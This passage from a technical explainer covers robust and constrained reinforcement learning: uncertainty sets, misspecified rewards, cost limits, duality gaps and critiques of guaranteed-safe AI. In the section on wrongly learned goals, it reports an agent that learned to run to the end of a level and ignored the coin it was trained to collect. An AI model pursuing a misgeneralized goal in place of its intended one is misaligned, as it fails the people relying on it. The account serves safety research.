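A Kullback-Leibler or chi-square ball leaves out every next state that the nominal model excludes, so its guarantee doesn't cover those states. A total variation ball includes them, but the agent still has to know how to act there, and Lu and colleagues showed that a learner that never visits such a state in training may have no way to find out. Neither guarantee covers a state missing from the model altogether, such as the workshop fire in the first section.

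An agent can instead stop when its environment no longer resembles the one it was trained in. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies this to imitation learning, where an agent copies an expert. Its method learns to detect when the dynamics have changed too much and then abstains, with a statistical guarantee that requires no assumptions about the size or structure of the change. This helps if stopping is safe, as it is for most robot arms but not for an aircraft in flight.

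### Wrong rewards and wrongly learned goals

If the written reward is wrong by at most $\beta$ per step, subtracting $\beta/(1-\gamma)$ from the guarantee corrects for it. For the machine, an error of up to 0.5 lowers the guarantee from 77.98 to 72.98. If the reward omits something important, the guarantee can be far from the true return. Suppose every run of the machine causes unrecorded harm worth 9. With a breakdown probability of 0.1, the policy of running slow still earns the guaranteed 77.98 in recorded reward, but its true return is −4.59. More caution about the transitions would not reveal the problem, because the calculation uses the wrong reward under every kernel.

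An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and co-authors trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. An exact robust planner would avoid this mistake if someone had thought to include levels with the coin elsewhere in its uncertainty set, because running to the end would then have a low worst-case return.

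Even then, the worst-case return can be a poor training objective. If the set also contains one level whose coin is out of reach, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, and the objective no longer favours collecting coins over running right. Regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the policy's return there, avoids this because it is zero on an impossible level. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek and co-authors proved that approximately maximizing the average return can produce a wrong goal and that minimizing the worst-case regret cannot. In their grid worlds, domain randomization produced wrong goals. Methods that select training levels by regret did so less often but did not always find the minimax-regret policy.

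### Rare catastrophes and cost limits

The robust objective is the lowest expected return over the uncertainty set, so a robust planner can still choose a policy that causes rare disasters. Suppose a reckless way of running a plant earns 0.2 more reward per step but, with probability 0.0001 per step, causes an accident that reduces the reward by 1,000. At $\gamma=0.9$, the extra reward is worth 2 and the accidents lose 1 in expectation, so a robust planner chooses the reckless way as long as the accident probability stays below 0.0002 for every model in the set. Over a million steps, this would cause about a hundred accidents on average. Discounting makes the problem worse, because an accident 50 steps ahead counts only 0.5% as much as an immediate one.

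A robust constrained decision process therefore sets a separate limit:

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal U}R(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal U}C(\pi,P)\le b,$$

where $C$ is an expected total cost. If each accident costs 1 and the total is undiscounted, the expected cost is at least the probability of having any accident. A limit of 0.01 then keeps that probability at or below 1% for every kernel in the set.

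Chen and colleagues trained a robot arm to open a drawer without pushing its joints too far. They compared ordinary domain randomization with SPiDR, which adds a penalty to the cost wherever randomized simulators disagree about the next state. Both methods reached about 99.6% of full performance, but SPiDR kept to the cost budget in 84% of episodes and domain randomization in none.

Without model uncertainty, the primal-dual method can enforce a limit on cost. It subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the return for each unit of cost above the limit, solves the resulting unconstrained problem, and adjusts $\lambda$ until the policy meets the limit. This works because return and cost are both linear in how often the policy visits each state and action, and the achievable visit frequencies form a convex set. At the right $\lambda$, the penalized problem therefore has the same value as the constrained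 one, a property called strong duality.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, showed that strong duality can fail once the model is uncertain. Their counterexample has two states and one uncertain probability. In a version with numbers, a robot receives a reward of 1 per step while it works. It can instead try to reach an inspection station, and the attempt succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 1. After one step at the station with no reward, it returns to work. The expected discounted number of inspections must be at least 1, with $\gamma=0.9$.

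| Probability of trying | Guaranteed return | Guaranteed inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.494 | 6.92 | 1 |
| 1 | 5.26 | 1.84 |

The return is lowest if every attempt succeeds, and the number of inspections is lowest if only a quarter succeed. Because these two worst cases come from different kernels, the middle policy falls below the straight line between the other two. Whatever weight is put on inspections, the best policy is therefore either never to try or always to try. The two tie at a weight of 2.58, where the relaxed problem has value 7.42, which is 0.50 more than any stationary policy that meets the requirement can guarantee. If the success probability were known, return and inspections would always add up to 10, so the trade-off would be a straight line and there would be no gap.

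The unconstrained robust problem has no comparable gap. For convex, compact rectangular uncertainty sets, Grand-Clément applies a minimax theorem to each Bellman update and proves that the value is the same whether the policy or the kernel is chosen first. The proof relies on each update having a single worst case, and a constraint adds another.

Randomizing once at the start closes the gap in the robot example. The robot always tries with probability 0.544 and never tries otherwise, which guarantees one inspection on average and a return of 7.42. Zhang and co-authors proved strong duality for such mixtures in 2024. The remedy is unattractive for safety because 46% of the robots would never be inspected.

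Ma and colleagues note that a duality gap does not rule out convergence of the primal-dual method, but their algorithm uses no Lagrange multipliers. It adapts an older algorithm that improves the return when the policy satisfies its constraints and otherwise reduces the violation. The earlier epigraph method of Kitamura and co-authors (2025) turns the objective into another constraint and finds the tightest achievable bound on it by bisection. It needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ policy updates for each trial bound, and each update requires a computationally demanding robust evaluation.

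*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* removes the halving. It writes the objective as a worst-case cost $C_0$ between 0 and $H$, and the limits as $C_n\le b_n$, and then minimizes

$$\max\Big\{\frac{C_0(\pi)}{\lambda},\;\max_n\big[C_n(\pi)-b_n\big]\Big\}.$$

A policy that meets every limit scores at most $H/\lambda$. The minimizer scores no higher than any such policy, so it exceeds no limit by more than $H/\lambda$, and its objective cost is no higher than that of the best policy within the limits. If the best policy is known to stay a margin $\xi$ below every limit, tightening the limits by $\xi$ removes the violation. The paper claims this takes on the order of $\xi^{-2}\epsilon^{-2}$ updates, or $\epsilon^{-4}$ if the margin is unknown and a violation of up to $\epsilon$ is acceptable. On four test problems, the method ran two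 to four times as fast as the epigraph method at $\gamma=0.9$.

Taking the maximum over several cost functions is equivalent to letting an adversary choose from a finite list of cost tables, and that problem is NP-hard to approximate even with sa-rectangular transitions (see the section on shared uncertainty). Unless P = NP, neither of these rates can hold for every such problem, so the proofs must either rely on a condition that excludes the hard cases or be mistaken. The epigraph analysis relied on the gradient-dominance claim that Kitamura and co-authors later refuted.

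An agent with a safety constraint can also guarantee more reward if it remembers its path. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, give an example in which a process passes through one of two states, each with nominal probability one half. The first yields a reward of 1 and the second a safety credit of 1. At the last step the agent chooses between a further reward of 1 and a further credit of 1, and its expected credit must be at least 1. An agent that remembers its path can choose whichever it has not yet received, so it always ends with a reward of 1 and a credit of 1. If the probability of each middle state may be off by 0.1, an agent that sees only the current state must choose the credit with probability 0.6 to be safe, and its guaranteed reward is then 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Without uncertainty, both agents can get an expected reward of 1.

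Their algorithm therefore includes the credit still needed in the state and solves a small linear program at each step. For $n$ states, $m$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, it needs on the order of $nmH^5/\epsilon^2$ samples from a simulator to come within $\epsilon$ of both the best return and the limit. With 1,000 state-action pairs, 10 steps and $\epsilon=1$, that is $10^8$ samples, ignoring constants. Ganguly and Ghosh estimate that earlier methods needed at least on the order of $\epsilon^{-8}$ samples. Their step-by-step version requires enough expected credit from every situation the agent reaches, which is stricter than a limit on the overall average.

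### What the state description leaves out

Real environments often depend on things that the state omits, such as a machine's wear or customers' learned expectation of discounts. With an sa-rectangular set, the guarantee still holds if the hidden factor only moves probabilities within the set, by the step-by-step argument above. For example, the guarantee of 77.98 holds if hidden wear raises the breakdown probability at slow speed from 0.02 to 0.1 and a repair resets it, but it no longer holds if wear raises the probability to 0.3.

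Other omissions change what the agent sees or when its actions take effect. In the robust model, the policy acts on the true state, so no set of kernels over the original states can represent blurred camera images. Chen and colleagues tested a robot policy that acts on images and language instructions. It kept 95% of its performance under the strongest change in gravity and 33% under the strongest blur. A walking robot lost about two thirds of its score when its actions took effect late, because delayed corrections made it fall. Adding recent commands to the state would let the model represent a delay, but only if the designer knows about it. When several shifts occurred together, the strongest robust methods fell below half of their normal score.

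### Can anyone trust the set?

Some proposals for safe AI build on models like these. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) calls for a world model, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that an AI system meets the specification in the model. A robust constrained process is a small example of this design. The uncertainty set is the world model, the cost limit is the specification, and a worst-case value calculation is the proof.

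Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, addresses the problem that the world is too complex for any single hypothesis to be exactly right. Each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, and the agent values an action by its worst case over the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe only part of the world. For example, it might limit the chance that running slow breaks the machine to at most 10% and leave the weather unconstrained. The agent has many such hypotheses and has to learn which hold.

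In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy let Nature pick from the set at every step, knowing the past. They measure regret against the best guaranteed value under the true hypothesis. Their upper and lower bounds don't match, but the bounds do determine which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn at a polynomial rate. For small robust reinforcement learning problems, they improve on earlier regret bounds, though without an efficient algorithm. Their learner faces the adversary while it learns, whereas the learner in Lu and colleagues' setting trains only on the nominal model.

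Critics object that no uncertainty set can be trusted to contain the real world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes a version of this argument about formal proofs. It argues that a proof applies to a model, and that the physical situations that worry people most are too complex to model and measure well enough. Enlarging the set does little to answer this objection, because planning against a set wide enough to include every conceivable event guarantees almost nothing.

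The objection that the true model may lie outside the uncertainty set is weaker when hypotheses are partial, because a set can constrain some parts of the environment and leave the rest open. Petrik and Russell also show that the guarantee can hold even if the true kernel lies outside the set. Using a single estimated model, the usual alternative, requires a stronger assumption than using a set that contains it.

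An operator can also check part of the assumption during use. If slow running breaks the machine at most 10% of the time, the chance of 20 or more breakdowns in 100 slow runs is at most about 0.2%, so such a record would be good reason to stop trusting the set. This check does not work for rare disasters. If each run has a 0.0001 probability of destroying the plant, a thousand runs will pass without incident about 90% of the time, and even that record rules out only probabilities above about 0.003 at 95% confidence. The limit for such events has to come from knowledge of how the plant works, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that knowledge is.
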